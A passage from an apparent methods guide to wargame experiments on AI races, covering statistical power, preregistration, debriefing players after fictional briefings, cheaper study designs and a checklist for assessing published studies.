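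### What a null result can exclude

The same arithmetic shows that some published null results provide little information. The table assumes a yes-or-no outcome near 50% and two arms of nearly equal size. The third column gives the minimum detectable effect, and the last gives the effects that a study could exclude if it found no difference at all between its arms.

| Study | Units | Effect it would find 80% of the time | What an observed difference of zero would exclude |
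|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 29 individuals | 52 points | Effects above 36 points |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 48 teams | 40 points | Effects above 28 points |
| SIGNAL, tailored nuclear weapons | 425 games | 14 points | Effects above 10 points |

Lamparth and colleagues detected no effect of the AI weapon's accuracy. Suppose 30% of teams would approve an inaccurate weapon and 55% an accurate one, a difference large enough to matter to a defence ministry. A study with 24 teams in each condition would fail to detect it more than half the time.

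The figures for CSIS are generous, because its players deliberated in shared rooms and so were not independent. CSIS found no significant difference in forcefulness, even though in the first round 36% of responses were of medium force (level 3 of 6) among players who knew the extent of the rival's AI, compared with 60% among those who didn't. A study this small would usually miss a real gap of 24 points. CSIS also wrote that its first-round results ran contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the rival had AI in both arms, so the experiment could not test whether AI itself causes escalation. CSIS says that future games need more observations and an arm in which the rival has no AI.

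To show that something makes no important difference, a researcher should state in advance how large a difference would be important. In the Aster study, that might be 15 points. With 192 teams, the confidence interval extends about 14 points on either side of the estimate, so the study could rule out a 15-point effect only if the observed difference were almost exactly zero. A study of this size can detect a large effect but is too small to rule out a moderate one.

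### Registering the plan

Before the first game, the researcher deposits a time-stamped plan in a public registry. It contains the briefings, escalation scale, coding rules, number of teams and analysis code, which the researcher has tested on made-up data. It also includes rules for absences. For example, a team can play with four people but not with three, and the organisers assign it a version of the game only once its members are seated.

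The plan names two main tests, one for each fact's effect on breaches. If neither fact matters, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 10%. Testing each effect at the 2.5% level would bring this back to about 5%, but the study would need about 230 teams instead of 190. All other comparisons are secondary, and the researcher has to report them as secondary even if one is more exciting.

Fixing the number of teams in advance limits the risk of a false alarm. If the researcher instead checks one of the main tests after 48, 96, 144 and 192 teams and stops as soon as it is significant at 5%, that test's chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 13%.

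The plan can cover the discussions too. A table in Lin-Greenberg's paper lists the remarks each explanation predicts, such as talk of punishment if anger drives retaliation. Because the paper states these expectations, readers can see that players who had lost only a drone worried more about America's reputation than the theory implied. In the Aster study, the plan might predict that teams in games with a lasting lead will talk about never catching up, and that teams in games with bad inspectors will accuse Birch of cheating.

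### Officials who leave with the wrong idea

Lamparth and colleagues obtained approval from their university's ethics board and informed consent from every player. An AI race game needs both, but it also carries a less familiar risk that players will leave with a false belief. Half of them, including people who may advise real governments, will have spent an afternoon acting on the claim that experts expect a twenty-year lead, a number the researcher made up. If belief in a lasting lead makes attacks more tempting, the study could slightly increase the danger it investigates.

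The consent form should therefore say that the briefings are fictional and that different teams read different ones. After the last move, the facilitator asks the team about its decisions. An article in War on the Rocks calls this debrief "analytically essential" because it lets players reflect on the logic behind what they did. The facilitator then shows everyone both versions of each passage and explains that nobody knows how long a real lead would last. If players saw both versions before the debrief, they might rewrite their reasons to fit what they had just learned.

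The researcher should check that the correction worked by asking players to estimate the length of a real lead again, first before they go home and then by email a month later. If those who read "twenty years" still give longer estimates than those who read "six months", the debriefing was too weak, and the researcher should contact the players again and strengthen the debriefing for later events.

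Lamparth and colleagues published their data and code but withheld information whose release would have violated players' privacy. An AI race wargame needs similar care, because there are so few senior AI officials that an age, a former job and a nationality may be enough to identify one. An official might not want colleagues to read that they voted to bomb a data centre in the game. The plan form should ask for the target and intended effect of any sabotage, but never for the technical method. This keeps secrets out of the records and avoids compiling expert advice on how to attack AI companies.

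### Cheaper versions

The largest expert study so far, by Schneider and colleagues, had 115 teams, so 190 is ambitious. There are several ways to spend less:

- Use teams of three. The study still needs 190 teams, but only 570 people. It loses some of the variety of a real cabinet.
- Measure amounts instead of yes or no. If safety effort varies between teams with a standard deviation of 20 units, 126 teams are enough to detect a difference of 10 units.
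- Use the practice round. If a team's choice in the fishing dispute has a correlation of 0.5 with its later choices, adjusting for it reduces the number of teams needed by about a quarter, to roughly 143. The safety effort in the first move wouldn't do for this purpose, because teams have already read about the lead by then.
- Run eight team games and treat them as case studies, as Lin-Greenberg did with seven. This can reveal why teams cheat, but it can't measure how much more often they do so.
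- Give individuals the scenario online. This is the cheapest option and a good way to choose between treatments before paying for a wargame.

An informal experiment on LessWrong, an online forum, shows the appeal and the danger of the online option. In *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, some participants read a story in which an AI development threatens national security, and 38% of them authorised a military strike. But the national security team in the story unanimously recommends the strike, so we can't tell how many of the 38% feared the AI and how many were deferring to the experts. A second version in which the advisers disagree would have helped distinguish the two and would have cost almost nothing to add.

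The experiment did have a control group for another question, the chance that the US and China will allow mutual inspections of their AI labs and data centres. People who had read the story put it at 28%, compared with 23% in the control group. This is a forecast of what others will do, so it doesn't show whether the readers themselves would accept inspectors.

### A checklist for someone else's study

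Letchford and colleagues suggest five criteria for an experimental wargame: randomisation, replicability, controllability, instrumentation (recording what players do) and neutrality. The questions below turn these criteria into things a reader can look up, and add others about size and interpretation. Failing the first question usually invalidates the study, while failing most of the others only limits what it can show.

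1. What did the researchers assign at random, and how many of those units were there? Ignore the number of players if they decided in teams or shared a room.
2. Do the versions differ in only one fact? Read the actual wording, since a summary may hide an extra threat or a friendlier tone.
3. Did players in every version notice the fact and believe it?
4. Could a peaceful team do what it wanted? Look for waiting, negotiating and conditional offers among the moves, and check whether the scoring punishes them.
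5. Who decided what happened after each move? An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that designers who act as umpires could steer a game towards the result its sponsor wants.
6. Did the researchers fix the outcomes, exclusions and number of games before they saw any data? Compare the registered plan with the published results.
7. How many games started in each version, and how many are in the analysis?
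8. How wide is the confidence interval? If the study reports no effect, find the largest effect that it could not exclude.
9. How many comparisons did the researchers make? One significant result out of twenty is what chance alone would be expected to produce.
10. Whose behaviour do the conclusions describe, and how closely do the players resemble those people?
11. Could another team run the same game? That requires the briefings, the facilitator's script, the rules and the coding instructions, and preferably anonymised data.
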